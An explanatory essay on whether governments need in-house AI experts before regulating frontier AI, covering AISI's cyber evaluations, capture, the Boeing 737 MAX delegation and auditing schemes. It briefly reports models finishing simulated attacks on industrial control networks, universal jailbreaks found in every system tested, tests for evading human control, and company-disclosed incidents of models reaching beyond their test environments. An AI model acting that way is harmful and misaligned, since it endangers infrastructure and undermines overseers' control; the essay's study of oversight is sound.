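# Technical Expertise in Government for Overseeing Advanced AI, and Whether Hiring Should Come Before Regulation

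## What government staff must do to oversee frontier AI

Governments employ specialists to check the work of companies that make aircraft, medicines and other products most people cannot inspect for themselves. Few governments have such specialists for advanced AI. The staff-first claim is that governments should therefore upgrade the staff of their agencies before they expand AI regulation. It combines three propositions: oversight depends on competent staff, those staff should include AI researchers with a doctorate or equivalent research experience, and the hiring should precede new rules. Someone can agree that competent staff are needed but reject the doctorate-level requirement or the order. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), for example, calls for collective action on AI that includes rebuilding government expertise,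 which does not imply that the action should wait for hiring.

The case for technical staff in government is partly democratic, because elected officials can only direct what someone answerable to them can check. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. Officials cannot meet that demand if the only people who can tell whether a company follows the rules work for that company. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a developer trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists. Hiring experts does not remove the need for trust, since a minister usually cannot check their work either, but the minister can dismiss them and a legislature can summon them. These staff can estimate how likely a model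 is to help someone attack a power grid, but elected officials should decide how much risk the country accepts.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly defines it by capability, without a fixed threshold for computing power. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Technical capacity is an agency's ability to do technical work itself or to judge the technical work of others, and it includes computing power and access to models as well as staff. Legal power is what the law lets the agency demand, forbid or punish.

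An agency can have technical capacity without legal power. The US Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026), has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported.

The capacity to oversee AI also differs from the capacity to use it, and most published statistics on "AI talent" in government concern use. The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, which covers 195 governments, measures whether a government can use AI for public benefit, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out. The two capacities overlap a little, because an office that buys an AI system should test it before relying on it. But a tax authority with an excellent chatbot may employ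 nobody who could tell whether a frontier model can hack into an electrical substation.

### Five tasks

If a company reports that its new model cannot help an attacker break into a power grid, what would a government have to do in response?

It would first need **a rule with a measurable threshold**, so that the company and an inspector could agree on how much help is too much. The EU AI Act, for example, applies stricter duties to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. This threshold is attractive because companies can count operations, but the count is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Much recent progress has come from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer on each problem, so rules tied only to training scale are likely to be incomplete, as Xavier (2026)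 argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, has measured how much extra computing helps models carry out simulated cyberattacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose by up to 59% when the budget went from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The operator needed no special skill to get this gain. A rule about power grids therefore has to state the token budget and the tools and network access the model starts with.

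The threshold also has to state a success rate. A model that succeeds in 3 out of 10 attempts falls below a threshold of "more often than not", but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts with it has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender who notices one will prepare for the next. A drafter who cannot follow this arithmetic will probably copy a number from a lobbyist or a neighboring country.

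Misclassifying a product's risk can be deadly. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 groundings as an example. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the risks of the flight-control software later implicated in two crashes, so it was labelled low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed.

**Testing the model** comes next, and staff have to interpret the score as well as record it. AISI's industrial-control test, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on the type of computer system that runs water plants and electricity networks. The most recent models in a series ending in February 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish. The testers looked at where it had stopped and warned, in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude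 Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part of the network. An untrained official would have taken the failure as support for the company's statement.

The caution was right. By mid-May the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Part of the reason may be that AISI had first examined an early version. The commentator thezvi noted in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the final version was substantially stronger.

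Governments also need to keep their testing teams after a good test is built, because the test can become obsolete within months. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

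**Reading a company's safety report critically** may be the most common of the five tasks, because most governments will never test a frontier model themselves. The company writes the report, chooses what goes into it and knows far more about the product than the regulator does, which economists call information asymmetry. Staff have little outside help in checking the report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, that no standardised external audits of those frameworks exist, and that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test.

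A competent reader would ask what testing supports the words "cannot help". They would ask whether the company tested the version now on sale, and whether it tested the model alone or with a human attacker who could help when it got stuck. They would also ask whether the safeguards were off, which shows what the model can do, or on, which shows what the public can get out of it. Finally, they would check the number of attempts, because a model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

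Saying that a model can "help" an attacker is ambiguous, because it could mean helping to plan an attack or to carry one out. Frenos, a security vendor, found that leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in roughly 90% of attempts, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The figure deserves some suspicion because Frenos sells security. Some of the plans also skipped critical steps or assumed access the attacker did not have, and the study did not show that the models could carry out an attack without human direction. A company that measured execution and a critic who measured planning could therefore disagree about whether the same model helps attackers, and both could be right.

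An official who misreads a test result may restrict a model for a poor reason or approve a dangerous one. In the Zero Energy test, the models had their safeguards disabled and faced automated protection but no human defenders, so the result does not prove that AI can break into any well-run company. A mistake in the router's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But the result could understate the danger in other ways, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker and considers its results a minimum estimate of their abilities.

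Officials may soon have to judge such disputes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work within AI companies and take serious unresolved concerns to a government body when a company's board fails to act. Staff at that body would then have to decide between two conflicting technical accounts.

Now suppose an intruder does get into a grid operator's network, and investigators find traces of the model on the intruder's machine. **Investigating the incident** means working out which steps the model performed, which the human performed, and whether the human could have managed without the model. Investigators can often answer only in part. In a January attack on a Mexican water utility that Yeni Şafak also described, the attackers used Anthropic's Claude to identify monitoring interfaces and then failed to breach the operational controls. Whether that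 counts as help depends on how hard the interfaces would have been to identify without Claude, and only someone who knows both industrial networks and language models can judge that.

To investigate an incident, staff need the logs, the exact model version and the skill to rerun events under different conditions. AISI has done this kind of work on itself, publishing a technical report after an incident in an exercise that ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. An agency without these skills has to rely on the company's explanation and may order the company to fix the wrong part of the system.

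**Proving a violation** is harder still, because a company can be wrong without breaking the law. If it said its model could not help and the model did, the agency might still have to show, depending on the rule, that the company knew better or that competent testing at the time would have revealed the danger. Reuel and colleagues made this point about a European liability proposal, under which a case would depend on whether harm was foreseeable and whether the developer had followed established good practice. Staff would have to establish what good practice was in the month of the report, repeat the test on that version of the model and explain the result to a judge against the company's own experts. Legal power matters most here, because without it the agency cannot make the company hand over the old version or the internal test results. But a subpoena is of little use to staff who do not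 know which files to request. Companies also adjust to what they think an agency can detect, and Reuel and colleagues note that a credible threat of detection improves compliance well beyond the cases that reach court.

### Rules that assumed missing methods

In 2024, governments lacked reliable technical methods as well as staff. Reuel and colleagues compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of the research, and found that many provisions relied on techniques that did not exist or did not work reliably. Both the EU and the US wanted developers to report very large training runs, but no method could verify whether someone was conducting one. EU law required providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, although nobody had built evaluations for a wide range of risks. The US government wanted to detect AI-generated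 content, but detection was unreliable for text, images and audio without a watermark.

Some of this is out of date, because President Trump revoked the US executive order behind several of those demands in January 2025, and cyber testing in particular has improved a lot. The lesson for the staff-first claim has held up better, and it both weakens and supports the claim. Hiring cannot make a rule enforceable if nobody knows how to measure what the rule forbids. But somebody has to invent the measurements, as government researchers at AISI did with their simulated networks, and an agency that only reads other people's results cannot do that.

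Reuel and colleagues acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence on how prepared governments were. On talent, they cited figures from a 2017 source showing that under 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while over 65% went into industry.

Later work has added to the list of needed skills. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) summarises a 2025 taxonomy by Reuel and others that divides technical AI governance into assessment, access, verification, security, operationalization (turning goals into workable requirements) and ecosystem monitoring. Access is a useful addition because even the best testers can do little with a model the company will not share. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), national authorities under the Act must also combine technical knowledge with regulatory and fundamental-rights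 expertise when they run sandboxes, the supervised settings in which companies try out new systems. This is some evidence that the shortage is not only of AI researchers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes an especially acute skills gap for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction and that the attacker in the power-grid example would most likely be using.

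### Rating the institutions

Researchers have also begun to rate the institutions meant to do this work. Prabhakar and colleagues built a framework of 25 criteria for national AI policy, with five-step scales beneath them. On the scale for an oversight body's resources and expertise, a policy that mentions neither gets the lowest score. The highest score requires guaranteed long-term funding, specific high-level expertise and plans to recruit, train and keep staff. A separate scale for legal force runs from a strategy paper with no obligations to a broad statute with strong penalties. A country can therefore score 5 for its law and 1 for the resources and expertise of the body meant to apply it.

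It scores a body's independence and its legal authority on one scale, which is a problem here because an agency can easily have either without the other. Prabhakar and colleagues also say that they score what a policy provides on paper, so a promise to hire fifty engineers earns credit whether or not they are hired.

The World Internet Conference's assessment rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 31, 2026. Its writing group was at Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The percentages below give the share of ratings that indicated relatively stable arrangements.

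| Area | Share of ratings | Strongest indicator | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organization | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Organization, resources and ability to implement (7 of 24) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and record-keeping (10 of 24) | Incident reporting (6 of 24) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modeling (11 of 24) | Risk mitigation and deployment controls (5 of 24) |

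So more of these countries can write a standard than have the resources to apply one, and only a quarter have an established way to learn of an incident like the one at the grid operator. This gives limited support to the view that governments have been legislating ahead of their competence. The World Internet Conference cautions against reading its sample as a ranking, and 13 of the 24 countries are rich. Laws are also easier to find in public documents than skilled staff are, which would make the gap look wider than it is. And because the ratings were taken on a single date, they cannot show whether a country's rules came before its staff, or whether passing the rules led it to hire its first staff.

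## In-house experts compared with expertise borrowed from companies and contractors

A government that lacks specialists can build in-house expertise by hiring people who answer to it, or it can borrow expertise from AI companies, contractors, outside evaluators or externally funded fellows. Almost every government will borrow some expertise, so the practical dispute is over which work it can safely leave to outsiders.

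### How dependence turns into capture

Governments are tempted to borrow expertise because companies know more than their regulators. Every regulated industry has this gap, but von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that it is unusually wide in frontier AI, because nearly all the relevant expertise sits inside the companies that governments want to regulate. An aviation regulator can recruit from airlines, air forces and universities, but few people outside a handful of companies have ever trained a frontier model.

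Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The familiar causes are money and jobs, as when a company donates to a politician's campaign or an official goes easy on a firm that might hire them next year. Capture can also occur when regulators come to see industry people as members of their own group, defer to them because they are powerful, or feel loyal to people they have worked with for years. An official captured in this way may sincerely believe that the company is right and do nothing that an anti-corruption rule would forbid. This kind of capture is also hard to prove because the company is sometimes right.

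Relying on companies for knowledge contributes to both kinds of capture. An official who learns about language models mainly from company researchers picks up their vocabulary and their sense of which risks are serious, and comes to admire people who can answer questions that nobody in the ministry can. The official also gains skills that are most valuable to those companies, so a job there becomes the obvious next step. The company also decides what to show the regulator. It can overwhelm the regulator with complex material or share a favorable selection, and a regulator with no other source cannot tell what is missing.

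Advisory panels have a similar weakness. The European Union's expert group on AI ethics had 52 members, four of whom were ethicists. According to von Knebel, the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favor of what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

Some legal scholars argue that governments should make fewer AI rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) draws on the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Agencies that lack expertise turn to the regulated industry for guidance, so companies like Google are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson would rather let judges apply general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence, to avoid creating an AI agency that the industry could capture. But a judge in a negligence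 case about an AI model also has to learn how the model works, usually from expert witnesses paid by the two sides.

### Who judges the outside experts?

The main argument for in-house staff is that someone in government must be able to tell a good outside report from a bad one. A ministry that cannot do this could hire a contractor to review the report, but it would then have to judge the contractor's work. Someone answerable to the public must eventually decide whether the testing was good enough, and they need to understand the testing to do that.

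Outside evaluators can be larger, faster and better paid than a government team, and they can start work while a ministry is still advertising the job. Governments also buy expertise in many fields without losing control of them. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that private firms audit the accounts of public companies, and an independent board under government oversight accredits those firms.

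This is a good reply to the claim that governments must do all the testing themselves. It is weaker against the narrower claim that they need people who can check the tests, which takes far fewer staff. Outside auditing works in accounting partly because the profession has settled standards, so two competent auditors with the same ledger should arrive at roughly the same profit. Methods for evaluating AI are less settled. Competent evaluators testing the same model may disagree about which attacks to try, how long to keep trying and what counts as success, so a government buying these tests has to know more about them than it would if the methods were settled.

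### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees carry out some of its safety checks for more than 50 years. Boeing's employees did most of the checks on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The most detailed official account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

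US law allows the FAA to authorize qualified people at a manufacturer to act on the agency's behalf. Boeing kept paying these designees while they tested and inspected its designs and decided whether the designs met federal standards. The FAA was then supposed to review their work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issue the certificate Boeing needed to sell the aircraft. The agency meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep anything safety-critical or new for its own engineers.

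In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX, about a third, to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks, or 87%. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, but later delegated those too.

MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions, and a reading from a single sensor was enough to trigger it. Boeing had not classified it as safety-critical. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots could not recover.

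The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 employees to oversee some 1,500 designees. Only 24 were engineers, and only 6 of those were senior. There were more than 60 designees per engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. A technical review that the FAA commissioned after the 737 MAX crashes found that some of the engineers were new to the job and had limited experience. It also suggested that those working on the MAX may have lacked the insight to assess compliance because they had been so little involved. An agency that stops doing a kind of work can gradually lose the ability to judge it, even if its staff stay the same.

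Boeing also had safety information that the FAA lacked. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to. Some designees raised safety concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the FAA, again because no rule required it. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of its designees said they had experienced "undue pressure".

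Senior FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favor on at least two issues, the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning. Staff unions also warned the agency in February 2017, a month before it certified the 737 MAX, that audits after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe designs.

The House committee's staff blamed regulatory capture for the FAA's weak oversight. Republicans on the committee called the staff's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general makes the report's findings on delegation hard to dismiss as party politics, since President Trump's transportation secretary was among those who requested the inspector general's reviews. The audit found that although Boeing and the FAA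 had followed the established process, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that designees were adequately independent.

"Capture" probably describes part of what went wrong, since managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers. But an office with 24 engineers and 1,500 designees would have missed things even if everyone in it had distrusted Boeing. The inquiries also disagreed about whether a more demanding process would have helped. Experts told a special committee of the Transportation Department that certifying the 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer, but a Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect".

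The case is a limited analogy for AI because the FAA did employ engineers, so it provides little evidence about a government that has no experts at all. If anything, it counts against the simplest version of the claim that hiring should come before regulation, because the FAA had technical staff, the legal power to refuse a certificate and decades of written standards, and it still approved the aircraft. Its engineers were too few, too far from the work and sometimes overruled, and hiring more of them would have solved only the first of these problems.

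US airlines had a single passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while designees were doing a large share of the FAA's certification work, so the case does not show that all delegation is reckless. The FAA's mistake was to violate its own principle by delegating the certification of a new, safety-critical system. Under the same principle, an AI regulator could delegate little, because almost everything about a frontier model is new. Most governments have never chosen whether to delegate, since AI companies were testing their own models before any agency existed to do it.

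Jay Clayton, whom Trump named AI czar in October 2026, has held up aviation as a model for AI, saying that the government promoted aviation and safety at the same time (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). But Ronnie Gipson, an aviation lawyer quoted by the House committee's staff, considers the FAA's process for approving design changes inadequate. Gipson calls it a remnant of the double mandate under which the agency once also had to promote air travel.

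### Auditors of AI companies

When outsiders test a frontier model, the company that made it usually picks them. The Federation of American Scientists complains that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that companies select. Such a vendor has a reason to be gentle, because if it writes a harsh report, the company can hire someone else next time, and other companies may notice. The vendor may also depend on the company for access to the model, so it can lose that access as well as the fee.

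On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact with four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models through internal controls, and an internal team should check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess them, and an independent board committee should receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The accord specifically covers models that hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

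Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it carries no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it, names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies also do not have to publish the audit results.

The accord gives the government less formal authority than the FAA had at Boeing. A Boeing designee acted on the FAA's behalf, and the aircraft could not enter service without the FAA's certificate. An auditor under the accord works for the company and reports to its directors, so the government may never hear of a serious finding. Independent directors are a check on a chief executive who would rather ignore bad news, but most directors are not AI researchers, so they find it as hard as a minister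 would to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

Officials and the companies later agreed on some dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Their board committees will "aim to" meet by the same January date. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company must have the standards it will be audited against.

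The accord has a reasonable defense. The National Law Review argues that companies have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that rules prescribing every safeguard could quickly become obsolete. Outside assessment can adapt faster, and it at least keeps managers from being the only judges of their own controls. The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The federal task force that Trump announced on October 4 has 120 days to report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so an early sign of whether that will happen may come around the start of February.

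The day before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists had published a plan to take the choice of auditor away from AI companies. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee private auditing firms and accredit them against minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay it fees, and it would assign each one an auditor. An auditor could then write a harsh report without losing the next assignment, because the company would have no say in it.

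The plan relies on private auditors partly because the federation doubts that federal agencies can stay independent. It cites the Supreme Court's decisions in *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to remove members of independent agencies. This is a serious objection to relying on in-house staff alone, because government experts may be independent of the companies but still fear a politician who can dismiss them.

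The clearinghouse would also have problems. A company with something to hide could choose not to opt in, unless customers, insurers or a later law made the audit worth having. Industry fees can also make an overseer dependent on the companies it oversees. Von Knebel notes that drug companies' fees fund a large part of drug review at the US Food and Drug Administration, and that reviews became faster while more drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons, though the fees may not be the cause. Accreditation could also protect the firms that get it first, as happened with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The federation would use some of the money to bring new auditors into the market, which might help.

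A government using the clearinghouse would also need in-house experts to write the minimum standards, notice when an accredited firm's work has become careless, and defend the decision to revoke its accreditation. A few dozen capable people might be enough, far fewer than testing every model would require.

### Fellows in Congress

Legislators also need technical advice, and much of what the US Congress gets comes from people it does not pay. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described a typical request from a congressional staffer as "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. Company briefings supply much of the missing knowledge. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million, though not all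 of this went on AI.

Fellowships are an alternative to the lobbyists. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. Hammond's organization runs its own fellowship to train mid-career staff and co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers, with trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics say such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry.

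These links could lead to capture even if no fellow takes instructions from a company. A fellow who owes the placement to an industry-linked funder and hopes for a career in the same small field may share its assumptions about which proposals are sensible. But the critics are arguing from incentives, and their case would be stronger with evidence that fellows had changed a bill in a funder's favor. A fellow can also explain to a legislator what a company's briefing left out, which is hard to do in an office with no technologist.

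Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, thinks the fellowships are broadly positive, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. He also asks why Congress relies on the private sector for brainpower when it "can just hire it itself".

Congress used to have its own technical experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Over 23 years, the office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee leaders. A politically balanced board of a dozen legislators oversaw it. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. It then cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money, slightly less than those four companies spent on lobbying last year. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

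Some of this work is now done in-house again. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a technology assessment team that has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kosar, who calls the team "better than nothing", does not expect such offices to attract people at the cutting edge of AI but thinks they can hire people who know far more than the average legislator. That may be enough for Congress, which has to ask good questions about bills rather than test AI models.

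### Moving between companies and government

Hiring people from AI companies is the quickest way to bring the companies' knowledge into government, and AISI has recruited former company researchers. These hires may still own shares in their former employer, have friends there, feel loyal to it, or want to return.

The evidence on this "revolving door" is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which industry preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, perhaps because toughness showed competence. If so, an ambitious official has a reason to learn the subject and enforce the rules. But there is also evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry during their final year in office. Both could be true, since an official might build a reputation by being strict and then become more lenient once a particular job seems likely. Short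 appointments would make the problem worse, because the final year would be a larger share of the official's term.

A British case from September 2026 shows how difficult these conflicts are to manage. Matt Clifford had built the taskforce that became AISI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money and holds a commercial license with Anthropic. On September 2, it became public that Anthropic had appointed him to run its international affairs, a job that covers relations with governments outside North America. Clifford intended to keep chairing ARIA, but five days later he announced that he was leaving, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026). Nobody alleged that he had done anything improper.

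Members of Parliament asked why the government had agreed to the double role. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of September 4 from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Chi Onwurah called it "a clear conflict of interest." She asked what assessment officials had made, what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal (stepping aside from the decisions concerned). In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked the government to publish its assessment and to say whether it would review its rules on moves between senior policy roles and large technology companies.

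Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied to Onwurah on September 18. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on July 31, assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and agreed on safeguards in August. Clifford would step aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and nobody would be allowed to use ARIA's information to benefit the company. During the handover period, which ran until November 6, ARIA would make no partnership agreements with Anthropic and would report to the department every two weeks. McDonald had also asked officials to consider stronger procedures for conflicts of interest. But he did not include the assessment or say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to be enough.

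ARIA funds research and does not regulate AI, so the case is only weak evidence about regulators, but it does show why recusal works badly in a small industry. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so a chair who has to step aside whenever a decision might favor Anthropic cannot do the whole job. A regulator overseeing five frontier companies would have the same problem with an expert who could not work on one of them, especially if no one else on the staff had trained a large model.

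Recusal cannot prevent the harm done when officials leave for AI companies. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told the Guardian that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. A cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for the companies they dealt with, would reduce this risk. But it would also make recruitment harder, as von Knebel warns, because it limits what people can do after leaving government. A researcher's knowledge of frontier AI can go out of date in months, so some of the best candidates would probably refuse a job that required them to spend a year away from the field afterwards.

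## Expertise and legal power in Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union have made nearly opposite choices about overseeing frontier AI. Britain has hired more than a hundred technical specialists who can test models but cannot require developers to provide them. EU officials can require a developer to provide a model, fine the developer and order the model off the market, but far fewer of them than in Britain could examine the model themselves.

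### Britain's testing institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 government taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later became the institute's chair. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute that November. Eastern Eye recalled that critics thought it might slow innovation or duplicate companies' existing work. AISI began with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In February 2025 the government gave AISI its present name and focused it on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses AISI, said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

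The AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Its website now lists more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. AISI also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. It needs a lot of computing because a model's test score depends heavily on how much computing the testers let the model use, as AISI's cyberattack tests showed.

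By comparison, CAISI gets about $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The same article says AISI received £240 million from the British government in 2025, presumably to last several years. On October 24, 2026, the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of AISI's current budget, though AFP doesn't say over what period it will receive the money.

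The institute tests how much models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, how well the models' safeguards hold, and how reliably they behave as intended. It also tests whether a model could carry out AI research, copy itself or evade human control, and it studies how AI could influence people's views.

AISI repeats its tests, so it can measure how models change over time. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers also look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. Finding one took them minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. A ministry without testers would have had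 to ask the companies about both trends.

Companies voluntarily give AISI access to their models before release. They benefit because AISI finds weaknesses they can fix before launch, and because they can tell customers that they gave the government access. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called this early access "really, really unique" and said that only the United States also had it, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. Less than a month later, AISI did not get early access to a major model.

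### When a company withholds a model

On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organizations without giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

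AISI had no legal power to insist on access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. It could only ask again or get ministers to ask. Waiting to test the model once it went on sale would not have worked, because Anthropic was not selling it to the public. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the US had access to the model, but that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

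In October Narayan said the government had spent weeks working with US officials and AI companies to keep AISI's early access, including at a gathering of developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. By then AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. Persuasion can therefore work, but it took weeks of high-level diplomacy to keep access that AISI had previously received routinely, and the White House could make the same request again.

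A legal right of access might have helped less than it seems. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers. A company also cannot obey both governments if one demands a model that the other has told it to withhold. The right would be most useful against a company that wants British customers but would rather not have its model tested.

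Members of Parliament want such a right anyway. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models or halt unsafe development. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee concluded that AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation and on AISI's ability to recruit. The committee would keep AISI as a source of evidence and create a separate regulator that could require independent checks, pause risky training and block a release. Ministers would decide how much risk the country accepts.

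Others would make AISI the regulator. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argued that AISI should take this role because it already has the technical expertise, and the campaign group ControlAI says the government has already promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. A single body would avoid hiring a second set of specialists from the same small pool. But a company's engineers probably speak more freely to a visiting researcher than to someone who can fine their employer, so AISI would lose some of that candor if it became the regulator.

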